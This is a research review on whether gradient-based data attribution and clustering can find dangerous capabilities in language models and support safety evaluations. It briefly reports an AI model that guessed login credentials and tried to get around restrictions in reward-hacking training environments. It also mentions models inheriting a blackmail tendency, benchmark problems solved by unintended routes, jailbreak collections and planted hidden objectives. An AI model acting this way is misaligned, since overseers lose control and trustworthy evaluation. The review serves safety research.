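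How much this matters depends on whether reinforcement learning creates new capabilities or mainly draws out existing ones. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) take the view that post-training in general mainly draws out existing capabilities. If they are right, an inventory based on pretraining text could still list most of the component skills. But it would miss how the model had learned to combine them, which may be what makes a long cyberattack possible.

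### Some hazardous knowledge depends on identifiable text

Studies that remove part of the pretraining data provide the best evidence on the other side. If a model trained without certain documents lacks a piece of knowledge, that knowledge depended on those documents, so there is a dependence for attribution methods to detect.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strongest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents, those containing at least two terms from a list. They then tested the models on biology questions related to biological weapons but not themselves dangerous. On a version without multiple-choice options to compare, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer. The effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on relevant text, over ten times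 as many as earlier safeguards withstood.

Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and compared removing whole documents from the training data with removing individual tokens. With token filtering, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Much of the medical knowledge therefore seems to come from short passages in documents about other things. An inventory that computes one gradient per document could easily miss these passages, because the rest of the document would dominate the gradient.

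In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found a similar dependence in models trained on protein sequences instead of text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but not others, and the effect grew with model size. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, one virus family in the removed data accounted for about 77% of the lost performance.

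Further training on the removed families also reversed the loss, for about $80 or less in computing costs. An inventory can therefore become outdated quickly if other people can fine-tune the model.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because it comes from a small part of the training data, whereas a tendency such as toxicity does not require precise knowledge. This is speculative, but it fits the finding in the previous section that removing documents barely changed how often an OLMo model told users that their feelings were valid. It also suggests that dangerous capabilities may be only partly traceable, because the specialised facts may come from identifiable passages while the general reasoning needed to use them comes from almost everywhere in the training data.

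But in all three filtering studies, researchers chose the subject before they looked for the data. O'Brien and colleagues built their list of terms from 24,453 documents that earlier researchers had collected for this purpose. The results show that some knowledge has a traceable source, but not that a query-free search would have found it.

### The missing blind test

Nobody appears to have published a convincing test of whether gradient or attribution methods can find a dangerous capability. Such a test would give searchers a model with a real dangerous capability, without telling them what it was, and count how often they found it. It would also include models without the capability, to measure false alarms.

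The models from *Deep Ignorance* would make a good first test, because O'Brien and colleagues released both filtered and unfiltered versions. One team could give another a matched pair without revealing which was which or what subject was missing. The second team would inventory each model and try to name the difference. Success would show that a method can detect missing knowledge of a hazardous subject even when the team using it doesn't know which subject to look for. It would not show that the method can detect the ability to carry out a long and dangerous task, because these small models lack that ability.

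## How accurate are these methods, and what do they cost on large models?

In a test on a small model, the most accurate attribution method predicted the effect of removing data almost perfectly. The methods that can search billions of tokens are much less accurate, and different kinds of method often give conflicting results. Clustering has only been done at small scale because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of tokens.

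### Retraining without the data

The most direct way to check a method's accuracy is to remove the documents it ranks highest, retrain the model and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A fair test also includes a separate run with the same number of random documents removed, because losing any data may do some harm.

In *Bergson*, which describes the open-source data-attribution library of that name, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this check on hazardous knowledge. They started with a filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* that knew little about weapons-related biology and fine-tuned it on 130 million tokens, mostly about that subject. They then scored each token with MAGIC, which follows an example's effect through every later step of training. When they removed the 10% of tokens with the most influence and trained again, the loss on a biosecurity test rose by 0.062, compared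 with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%.

So MAGIC found tokens that mattered. But a rise of 0.062 makes a typical correct answer only about 6% less likely, so the model must have kept most of what it had learned.

Retraining a large model for every query would take far too much compute. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) used a substitute that needs less compute, called the tail-patch score. They trained the finished model for one more step on the top-ranked examples and measured how much the probability of the queried text changed. They also compared this with retraining for four passages, using a small model trained on 2 million tokens of books. Their attribution method did best on both the tail-patch score and the retraining test.

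The check that needs less compute measures something slightly different, though, because one more training step on a passage can change the model's output even if the model could have learned the same thing elsewhere. It also favors methods that simply match words. On a model trained on Wikipedia, the passage chosen by BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words, changed the probability by 159%, compared with 134% for the researchers' own method and 4% for TrackStar, a gradient-based method. However, the researchers had left out one of TrackStar's corrections.

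### The linear datamodeling score

Removing the top-ranked documents tests only one end of a ranking. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests predictions for random parts of the data. Researchers choose many random subsets of the training data and retrain the model without each one. For each subset, they add up the attribution scores of the removed examples to predict how much the loss on a query will rise. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. Here is an invented example with four subsets:

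| Subset removed | Predicted rise in loss | Actual rise in loss | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.05 | 4 | 4 |

With *n* subsets, and *d* as the difference between a subset's two ranks,

LDS = 1 − 6 × Σ*d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1)) = 1 − 6 × 2 / 60 = 0.8

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and retrained it 400 times on different subsets. They averaged the scores over 50 queries:

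| Method | Information it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few saved copies of the model | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | Gradients and curvature of the final model | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Compressed gradients of the final model | 0.18 |

The large studies of language models in this field have used EK-FAC and TrackStar, the two methods with the lowest LDS. A method with a low LDS may still identify the few examples that matter most, because LDS is measured on random subsets, which contain mostly unremarkable examples. But a low LDS is a good reason not to trust the exact rank of a single document.

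The LDS also assumes that the effects of separate examples add up. The one-parameter model described earlier fitted the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 6 with their mean, 3. Removing the 3 changes nothing, and removing the 6 lowers the estimate by 1. Adding these exact effects predicts that removing both would lower the estimate by 1, but it actually falls by 1.5, to the mean of 1 and 2.

Text has the same problem. If two documents contain the same fact, removing either one from the training data may have no effect, even though removing both would keep the model from learning the fact. A skill learned from thousands of documents could therefore have no document that is influential on its own.

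### Looking for planted data

Researchers can test a method without retraining the model by planting examples in the data and checking whether the method finds them. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark based partly on this idea. One task mixes fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations. A harder version also includes conversations in which the model refuses a harmful request.

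They scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 if every unsafe example comes first and below about 0.01 for a random ranking. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, together with WildGuard, the program that rates how harmful a text is:

| Method | Ordinary harmless data | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Similarity of internal activity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
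| Similarity of gradients | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS | 0.627 | 0.372 |

The attribution methods often misclassified refusals as unsafe examples because the two looked alike, so a safety team searching for the source of a dangerous answer could end up deleting the examples that taught the model to refuse. Jiao and colleagues could not run EK-FAC on the 8-billion-parameter model, but its accuracy fell similarly on two models with about 1 billion parameters.

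Gradient methods did better at tracing facts. The researchers changed names in the training text, such as Microsoft to Google, to keep word matching from solving the task. With Pythia-1B, LESS ranked 50% of the relevant passages in its top 50, compared with 31% for BM25. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the best gradient method found 62.6%, and comparing internal activity found 62.5%.

The third task was choosing data for further training. Comparing gradients took 11 times as much compute as choosing at random, and raised average accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6%. Choosing texts by educational value, as rated by a small classifier, gave 47.7% and took almost no extra compute. No method was best on every task.

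When researchers plant data, they know which examples caused a behaviour, but those examples may be unusually easy to find. *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that its attribution methods worked on a planted mixture of harmless data and examples that cause emergent misalignment. A language model that read each document did best, followed by a probe. The same methods failed on most of the ordinary habits OLMo had learned, so success on planted data does not show that a method can explain natural behaviour.

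### What should an influence score predict?

Researchers questioned the accuracy of influence functions before anyone used them on large language models. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2021) found that the estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li et al., 2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of its tests. Among the reasons it gave were errors in approximating the Hessian and the fact that a change in parameters doesn't always change behaviour.

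In *If Influence Functions Are the Answer, Then What Is the Question?* (2022), Juhan Bae and colleagues argued that critics had compared the estimates with the wrong thing. They showed that the estimates often match retraining badly but are much better at predicting the effect of a little extra training on one example, which is how Grosse and colleagues interpret their scores. This gives the estimates a sound interpretation, but a developer usually wants to know what the model would be like if it had never seen the data.

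Another reply is that chance can hide the effect of removing a document. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models because they start from different random parameters or read the examples in a different order. Suppose the loss on a query varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing one document raises the average loss from 2.00 to 2.01. Two single runs would typically differ by about 0.07 by chance alone, seven times the true effect. Averaging 400 runs with the document and 400 without it reduces the uncertainty in the difference to about 0.004, which is small enough to detect the effect.

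Bruno Mlodozeniec and colleagues proposed in 2025 that attribution should predict how a document changes the whole distribution of models that training might produce. Averaging scores over several runs is a practical step in this direction, and Quirke and colleagues suggest it to improve accuracy.

This also helps interpret MAGIC's score of 0.98. Bergson can remove an example by setting its loss to zero, which leaves every other example in its original place and excludes most of the random variation. MAGIC predicts changes to one run extremely well, but another run on the same data might depend on different documents.

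### Attribution while a model learns a skill

In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tested this on a skill they could watch develop. They trained small models from scratch on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. The arithmetic consisted of single operations and problems that required multiplying and then adding. The 200 test problems reversed that order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. A model with 152 million parameters learned to solve all of them, while models trained without arithmetic solved none.

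MAGIC could not handle the whole training run. To see why, suppose that a one-parameter model trains with a step size of 0.1. Each later step multiplies an earlier small change by

1 − 0.1 × curvature

A curvature of 2 gives a factor of 0.8, so the change shrinks at each step, while a curvature of −0.04 gives a factor of 1.004, so the change grows by 0.4% per step. In the researchers' 86-million-parameter model, the quantity that MAGIC tracks grew by 0.4–0.5% per step for 30,518 steps, a total factor of more than 10⁵⁰. The standard 32-bit number format can only hold values up to about 3 × 10³⁸, and about 45% of the scores overflowed. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but their LDS was only 0.22 in one run and 0.17 in another, and neither was clearly better than chance.

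MAGIC worked much better over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues continued training the larger model for 100 steps from each of four saved copies, and MAGIC's typical LDS was at least 0.86 every time. Each stretch covered about 26 million tokens, compared with 3 billion in the full run. Comparing gradients at a single point in training gave an LDS close to zero.

One of the four stretches began before the model could solve any of the test problems, and the scores were still accurate (an LDS of at least 0.99). The test score was zero, but the loss was already responding to the training data. Attribution might therefore show which data is building a capability before an ordinary test detects it. MAGIC needs a query, so someone would still have to supply the test problems.

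The rankings did not carry over when the researchers changed the random seed, batch size or optimiser. The rank correlation between scores for the same blocks of text was never above 0.09. Rankings may be more repeatable in fine-tuning, since Paulo and colleagues got similar ones from two runs on bad advice, though they scored examples differently.

Patterns across kinds of data were much more stable. Worked examples and single arithmetic facts were consistently overrepresented among the blocks with the strongest effects, both helpful and harmful. The researchers then deleted one kind of data at a time and continued training:

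| Data deleted | Test problems solved (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have needed them partly to learn how to write its answers. Format mattered a great deal in these models, some of which solved up to 99% of a set of problems in a familiar notation but no more than 2% of the same problems in ordinary English.

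These results support linking each skill in an inventory to kinds of data rather than to a list of documents. Matlin and colleagues averaged their scores over groups of documents for a similar reason.

### Different methods give different rankings

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, found that different methods often don't point to the same documents. Agreement would have been some reassurance even without retraining. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 methods from four families, which rely on gradients, a model's internal activity, text embeddings or shared words. They fine-tuned seven models on each of five datasets and had every method score 1,000 documents for each pairing of model and dataset.

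Rankings from different families of methods had little in common, and the correlation between gradient and embedding methods was negligible. The pattern was similar across the models. Methods within a family agreed more, but still unevenly. For example, rankings from Hessian-corrected gradients had, on average, almost no correlation with those from uncorrected gradients.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. The corrected and uncorrected gradients agreed well on this test, and the researchers conclude that one method can sometimes stand in for another despite a low correlation. This conclusion needs care because the test fits a separate weight for each query, and the weight can be negative, so a ranking in exactly the reverse order would count as perfect agreement.

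The study did not retrain any models to check the rankings, so its results don't show which family is right. The families may measure different things. Word matching finds text that resembles an answer, while a gradient method estimates what would change the model. Because the families disagree, a developer can't replace a compute-heavy gradient method with a text search and expect the same documents.

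### The storage problem

For a model with 7 billion parameters, one document's gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Matlin and colleagues studied about 5.7 million documents, and storing the full gradients of that many would take

5.7 million × 14 GB ≈ 80 petabytes

If researchers compress each gradient to 65,536 numbers, it takes up 131 kilobytes, and the whole collection needs about 0.75 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive.

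Even compressed gradients take up a lot of storage for a complete training set. The documents came from a collection of 1.26 billion, which Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes as too many to analyse one by one. At 131 kilobytes per document, gradients for the whole collection would take up about 166 terabytes.

Bergson can also compute each document's gradient, compare it with the queries and discard it without storing anything. This avoids both the storage and the loss of detail from compression, but every new set of queries requires another pass through the data. Anyone who expects to run many sets of queries will therefore prefer to store compressed gradients.

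### What each shortcut gives up

**Random projection** multiplies the gradient by a large table of random numbers to produce a much shorter list of numbers. Gradients that pointed in similar directions still do afterwards. The typical error in a cosine similarity is about 1 divided by the square root of the list's length, or 0.004 for 65,536 numbers. An error this small hardly affects strong similarities, but it can hide weak ones. A skill that draws on many documents may have only weak links to each.

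TRAK, introduced in 2023, popularized this approach for attribution. TrackStar also corrects for curvature and scales every gradient to the same length, so that a few documents with very large gradients don't dominate the results. Quirke and colleagues think TrackStar's compression explains its low LDS.

**Low-rank projection** saves computation as well as space. A layer's gradient is computed from two lists of numbers, the activity and the error signal. LoGra, a method from 2024, compresses both lists before combining them, so it never has to build the full gradient. Suppose a layer connects 4,096 neurons to 4,096 others. Its gradient has 16.8 million numbers, and an ordinary random projection down to 4,096 numbers would need a table with 69 billion entries. LoGra could instead shorten each list from 4,096 numbers to 64, using two tables with 262,144 entries each, and then combine them into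 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers. But it loses any part of the gradient outside the chosen 64 directions on either side.

**Bayesian influence functions** avoid the Hessian. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many parameter settings close to the trained model, as researchers do for susceptibilities. For each setting, they record the loss on every training example and every query. The influence of an example on a query's loss is then

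influence = −Cov(loss on the example, loss on the query)

If the same small changes to the model tend to raise the loss on both the example and the query, the influence is negative, meaning that giving the example more weight should lower the query's loss.

This method works for any type of layer, while EK-FAC handles only some types and excludes normalisation layers, for example. Kreer and colleagues report that it predicts the results of retraining about as well as the best existing influence functions. But its scores contain sampling noise, and the sampler may explore the wrong settings, a problem that Ji and colleagues found with a related measure in Pythia-1B. The user also has to choose how far the samples may stray from the trained model, and no established rule exists for this choice.

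**Approximate unrolling** is a compromise between MAGIC and an ordinary influence function. SOURCE divides training into a few segments and assumes that the gradients and the curvature stay the same within each. It can therefore account for when the model saw an example, without following every step. In the GPT-2 test, it was more accurate than EK-FAC but far less accurate than MAGIC. Both SOURCE and MAGIC need copies of the model saved during training, so an outside evaluator with only the finished model can't use them to study its pretraining.

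**Probes** do not use document gradients. Kowal and colleagues found that their probes performed about as well as Concept Influence and ran more than ten times as fast. Probes work only when the behaviour corresponds to a clear direction in the model's activations, and they sometimes fail when the training data looks unrelated to the behaviour.

### Published scales and bills

The original test of TrackStar, by Tyler Chang and colleagues in 2024, appears to be the largest published run by amount of text. It used an 8-billion-parameter model and searched more than 160 billion tokens. The largest model in a published study of influence functions still seems to be the 52-billion-parameter one from 2023.

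| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Data examined |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient clustering (Michaud and colleagues) | 19 million | 10,000 tokens |
| Susceptibility clusters (Gordon and colleagues) | 1.4 billion | Up to 780,000 tokens |
| Sources of four benchmarks (Matlin and colleagues) | 7 billion | 10.5 billion tokens |
| TrackStar (Chang and colleagues) | 8 billion | Over 160 billion tokens |
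| EK-FAC (Grosse and colleagues) | 52 billion | Over 5 billion tokens in most experiments |

Current software can handle somewhat larger models. Quirke and colleagues tested capacity on a single machine with eight GPUs. They ran a plain gradient comparison on a 72-billion-parameter model, but ran EK-FAC only on models of up to 14 billion parameters. Plain comparison needs less memory because it ignores curvature.

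The published bills cover very different jobs, on several types of GPU:

| Job | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Rank the OLMo 2 preference data with a finished probe (Goodfire) | 12 |
| Rank the same data with LESS (Goodfire) | 128 |
| Trace four benchmarks to 576 kinds of document, with all related work (Matlin and colleagues) | About 37,000 |

Goodfire puts the cost of the OLMo 2 work at about $30 for the probe and $320 for LESS, a gradient-based method. Having a language model judge every pair cost $500. At Goodfire's price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, 37,000 GPU-hours would cost about $92,500.

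The larger GPU-hour total overstates the compute needed for gradients because it also covers sorting more than a billion documents by topic and format, scoring two further benchmarks, and running the unlearning experiments. Computing gradients takes roughly as much work as training on the same text once, and *LinMix* (2026) reports that training a 4-billion-parameter model on 80 billion tokens took 1,700 GPU-hours. At that rate, one pass over 10.5 billion tokens with a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 400 GPU-hours, or 1% of the total. Saving a separate gradient for each document adds to this, but the other stages must account for much of the rest.

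*LinMix* also avoids gradients, instead training many small models on different data mixtures to attribute performance to broad categories of data. Training 3,072 models with 30 million parameters each took about 700 GPU-hours, not counting the time to test them. This method measures the effects of real training instead of estimating them, but it cannot trace anything to a single document. Models this small also don't acquire advanced capabilities, so they can't show where those capabilities come from.

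### Why comparisons limit clustering

An attribution method compares each document with a fixed set of queries, so ten times as many documents require ten times as many comparisons. Clustering methods such as Quanta Discovery from Gradients instead compare every token with every other, so ten times as many tokens require ten times as many gradients but a hundred times as many comparisons.

Storing one two-byte similarity for each pair of *n* tokens takes about *n*² bytes. The table compares this with the space for the gradients themselves, compressed to 65,536 numbers each:

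| Tokens | Compressed gradients | Similarities between all pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (gradient clustering, 2023) | 1.3 gigabytes | 0.1 gigabytes |
| 780,000 (the Pythia-14M inventory) | 0.1 terabytes | 0.6 terabytes |
| 800 million | 105 terabytes | 640,000 terabytes |

Above about 131,000 tokens, the similarities take up more space than the gradients. The last row shows the sample size needed to expect 20 examples of a skill that the model uses once in 40 million tokens. A large developer could store 105 terabytes of gradients without much trouble, but not 640,000 terabytes of similarities. Spectral clustering would also have to find the eigenvectors of the similarity matrix.

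Bayesian influence functions help with only part of this problem. Kreer and colleagues can calculate the influence between all pairs of tokens in one batch, while EK-FAC would need a separate pass for each token. With 400 samples, storing the losses for 800 million tokens would take only 640 gigabytes, but a full table of influences computed from them would still grow with the square of the number of tokens.

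Researchers can avoid the full table if they accept an approximation. K-means compares each token only with the centre of each cluster, which is why Marks and colleagues could use it on 100,000 tokens. However, the analyst must choose the number of clusters first. Gordon and colleagues kept only the 45 closest neighbours of each token, which reduced about 300 billion possible pairs to 35 million links. Approximate nearest-neighbour search can find such links without checking every pair, but it sometimes misses one. A few missing links would not break up a skill with thousands of examples, but they might split a rare skill with only 20 into pieces too small for the algorithm to keep.

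## Could these methods complement dangerous-capability evaluations?

Gradient and attribution methods could help evaluators decide what to test and understand why a model got a particular score. They can't replace the tests, because they don't measure how well a model performs a harmful task. No developer appears to have reported using gradient clustering or influence functions to support a pre-release decision about a dangerous capability, although at least one uses other evidence from inside its models.

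### Choosing what to test

A skill inventory would most naturally be used to suggest subjects for new tests, but there is little evidence for this use. The searches of preference data found behaviours that broad tests had missed, such as flattery about physics. *GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) reports that its unsupervised gradient method, GradDiff, identified the poisoned trait in a testbed of clean and poisoned training data from teacher models. These are all tendencies rather than capabilities, and nobody has yet used a gradient method to propose a test that then revealed a dangerous capability.

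Suppose a developer worries that its cyberattack tests are too narrow. Staff take 2 million passages about software, compute the model's gradient on each one and cluster the gradients. A language model labels one cluster of 300 passages "device settings". An engineer reads 50 of them, finds that 44 concern how factory controllers check that a software update is genuine, and changes the label to "update checks in factory controllers".

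None of the developer's tests involves these controllers. Staff therefore build 40 simulated ones, each with a flaw in its update check, and count how often the model manages to install an unapproved update. They use a version of the model without refusal training:

| Model and set-up | Tasks solved (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Previous model, with tools | 3 |
| New model, no tools | 4 |
| New model, with tools | 22 |

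Staff got the idea for the test from the cluster, but they still had to correct its label, build the tasks and give the model tools before the capability showed. Even then, a score of 22 out of 40 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 69%. If the threshold were 50%, the developer would need more tasks to tell whether the model had crossed it. Halving the uncertainty would take about 160 tasks in total.

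Most clusters would not reveal a dangerous capability. Reading 500 clusters at ten minutes each would take about 83 hours, and building a good test for each would take far longer.

### Why a cluster can't supply the score

A cluster indicates that a model handles some examples alike, but doesn't measure how well. In the two-parameter model from the first section, examples A and B have losses of 1 and 4, and their gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.99. If both parameters are set to 0, the model predicts 0 for everything and both losses rise to 25. The gradients become (−30, −10) and (−20, −10), but their cosine similarity is still 0.99, so a clustering method would group A and B in either model.

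In a real network, training changes the directions of the gradients as well as their lengths, so a cluster is better evidence of learning than this example suggests. Reporting the loss on each cluster would also help. But a low loss on passages about update checks shows only that the model predicts those passages well, not that it can defeat an update check. In the invented case, the previous model solved only three tasks, though it might have had the same cluster and a similar loss.

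### Comparing a model before and after a training stage

The evidence is strongest where researchers can compare a model before and after a training stage. Goodfire's researchers made this comparison when they studied the OLMo 2 model that began to comply with harmful requests that included a word limit. A developer could use such comparisons to decide which tests to repeat after each round of fine-tuning.

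Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on one snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it worked about as well on other snapshots, so staff could follow the same features through later training. But comparing snapshots shows only what changed between them. If a model learned a dangerous skill in pretraining, comparing snapshots from before and after a later stage may reveal nothing unusual.

### Checking for leaked answers

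A model may get a high score because it saw the answers in training. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a search of the training data finds 30 of the questions together with their answers. If the model answers 29 of those 30 correctly, it answers 51 of the other 70 correctly, or 73%. If the two groups are equally hard, 73% is a better estimate than 80% of how it would do on new questions.

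An ordinary text search can find exact copies, and influence functions might also find reworded ones. Influence functions might also help distinguish a remembered answer from a general method, as in the work by Ruis and colleagues. But that work covered elementary mathematics, not the long tasks that matter most in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

Training data attribution can't detect answers that leak during the test itself, but rerunning the affected problems with the leaks blocked shows directly whether the model can solve them without those answers. In a revision of its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic corrected the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of web research. A better check had found nine more problems that the model solved in an unintended way, and marking these wrong lowered the best single-agent score from 74.72% to 74.01%. The check also flagged 11 problems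 in a multi-agent version of the test. When staff blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the agents still solved five.

### Tracing a failure to its data

If a test reveals a bad behaviour, attribution could help a developer find the data to change. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution's distinctive contribution is explanation. It also cautions that the examples that most influenced a model aren't necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

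Developers can sometimes find the cause without attribution. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic noticed through manual review that some computer-use tasks rewarded destructive actions. A few opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, so training favoured guessing one. In a follow-up test on different tasks, every Claude model tried to guess the credentials every time, and Mythos 5.1 made more serious attempts to get around the restrictions in about 20% of runs. Anthropic then audited all the computer-use environments, found that about half rewarded or allowed hacking, and withdrew those from future training runs until it could improve them.

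The cause of a behaviour is easier to find when the training data resembles it. An early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes mentioned instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published experiment. Anthropic believes that the model had trained on transcripts released with the experiment. A made-up company name is easy to search for in training data, but a general habit has no equally distinctive term to search for.

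Some behaviour may have no particular source. WebWire's *When AI art has no author* (2026), a press release about MIT research, reports that images from generators trained on large datasets often can't be traced to particular training data. Removing the documents that plainly display a trait may also not stop a model from learning it. Rosser and colleagues describe earlier work in which a student model picked up traits such as a tendency to blackmail from its teacher, even after researchers had filtered out such documents.

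### Having one model write tests for another

Gradients are only one way to look for untested capabilities. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, had one model, the "scientist", write tests for another, the "subject". Their method repeats four steps:

1. The scientist receives a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new type of task, with instructions and a way to score the answers.
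2. It compares the task with the most similar earlier ones and discards it if it is not "interestingly new".
3. The subject attempts the task several times.
4. A program or a judge model scores the attempts. Tasks that the subject consistently solves count as capabilities, and those it consistently fails count as failures.

With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks in 25 groups, at about ten cents per task. Among the surprising results, GPT-4o solved a new logic puzzle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three arithmetic operations in a row. Human reviewers judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Automatic scoring matched human judgements with an F1 of 0.86, although it was slightly too lenient and less reliable on very difficult tasks.

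The resulting list depended heavily on which model acted as the scientist. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote the tests for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 tasks in 46 groups, including unusual ones such as designing a language for a species that communicates by echolocation. The GPT-4o list was also incomplete, since about 20% of its proposals still counted as new after 5,000 rounds.

Each entry on such a list comes with a score, which is a big advantage over a gradient cluster. But the method has the usual weaknesses of tests. All the tasks in the study took a single exchange of text, whereas a cyberattack takes many steps. The models in the study are also far behind current ones, and a stronger scientist would presumably write harder tests. Lu and colleagues recommend using the method to supplement existing tests, not replace them.

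### Reading skills from internal activity

*Characterizing Model-Native Skills* describes AutoSkill, a method for finding skills in a model's activations. It averages the activations over each worked solution in a large collection. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these averages vary most, then the next such direction at right angles to it, and so on. Another language model reads the solutions at both ends of each direction and suggests labels.

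The directions depended on the model. In Llama3-8B, the main direction ran from symbolic calculus to conceptual reasoning about topics such as graphs. In Qwen2.5-3B, it ran from calculus to proofs about game strategies.

The researchers used the directions to choose training data. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 57.75% on three mathematics tests after training on 10,000 examples chosen this way, compared with 52% for random examples and 56.33% for the better of two datasets built around human-defined skills. So the directions capture something that matters for training. It is less clear that they are skills, since one runs from "short arithmetic answers" to "long rigorous proofs", which partly describes a style.

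A safety experiment in the same paper may be more useful to evaluators. The researchers collected 1,494 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, from 32 papers. Many that looked different produced similar activations. The researchers picked 100 that covered the widest range of activations and used them for safety training. The trained model refused 498 of about 2,000 attacks, compared with 461 for a model trained on a random selection. The gain is small, but the same technique could help an evaluator avoid filling a test with questions that differ only in wording. It can't add a missing subject, because it only selects from questions already in the collection.

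### Comparing a model with its peers

*Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (Wu and Che, 2026) describes a way to find what is unusual about a model by comparing it with others. Wu and Che train one set of sparse features, the "atlas", on the activations of four reference models. They then use the atlas to predict as much of a new model's activations as they can, and subtract the prediction. If three of the new model's activations are (3, 5, 2) and the atlas predicts (3, 1, 2), the residual is (0, 4, 0), so the second activation contains something the atlas does not explain. They train a second set of features on the residuals to describe what is left over.

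To test this, they fine-tuned versions of two models, Mistral and Qwen, to promote a fictional dessert brand, defend Ptolemy's astronomy or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the top-ranked feature matched the planted objective. On Mistral, the best match ranked 12th with an ordinary sparse autoencoder and ninth with a tool that compares two models at a time. Suppressing the top six features reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none.

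However, Wu and Che already had prompts that brought out the objective. They ranked the features by how much more active each one was on those prompts than on control prompts. The method explained a known difference very well, which is easier than discovering one.

A residual feature isn't necessarily new, either. The atlas left 73% of the variation in Qwen's activations unexplained, but it left 53% unexplained even when Qwen was one of the reference models. The comparison also treats anything that all the reference models share as normal, so it would not reveal a dangerous capability that every leading model had, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack.

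### Who can use which method

The methods need very different kinds of access:

| Method | Access to the model | Text or data |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Capability Discovery | Queries only | None |
| Model-native skills | Activations | Any suitable collection |
| Reference feature atlas | Activations, including those of the reference models | Any suitable collection, plus prompts for the audit |
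| Gradient clustering and susceptibilities | Weights | Any suitable collection |
| POLCA | Copies saved throughout training | Any suitable collection |
| Influence functions | Weights | The training data |
| Searching preference data (Movva and colleagues) | None | The preference data |

Here "weights" means the model's parameters. A developer that has saved the right copies has everything in the table. An outside evaluator who can only send queries is limited to the first row, which is one reason so many attribution studies use the open OLMo models.

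Outside evaluators can also have little time with a model. The UK AI Security Institute tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days. Apollo Research, which tests models for signs of misalignment, received one snapshot on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. That may be enough time to run prepared tests, but it leaves little for clustering gradients, reading the clusters and building new tests from them.

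Disclosure laws don't give evaluators the training documents that an influence function needs. Orr (2026) explains in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that California and the European Union both require developers to publish summaries of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is one example. Evaluators may learn from these summaries what kinds of sources a developer used. California's law does not expressly require a searchable list of individual works, according to Popular AI (2026) in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, and xAI is challenging even the present requirement in court.

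A developer could run the analysis using queries chosen by an evaluator, but the evaluator would then have to trust the results. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, points out that outsiders currently can't confirm that a published safety test used the same system as the one released, or that the transcripts are complete. Tang contrasts this with operating systems, where published fingerprints of each component let outsiders check what they are running. Similar fingerprints for models and datasets would make the developer's results easier to trust.

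### What developers already do

Safety frameworks rely mainly on tests. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to regularly evaluating its models against thresholds for catastrophic risk, and Google's framework uses the early warning evaluations described in the first section. Both companies define their thresholds by what a model can do, so a cluster or an influence score can't show by itself that a model has crossed one.

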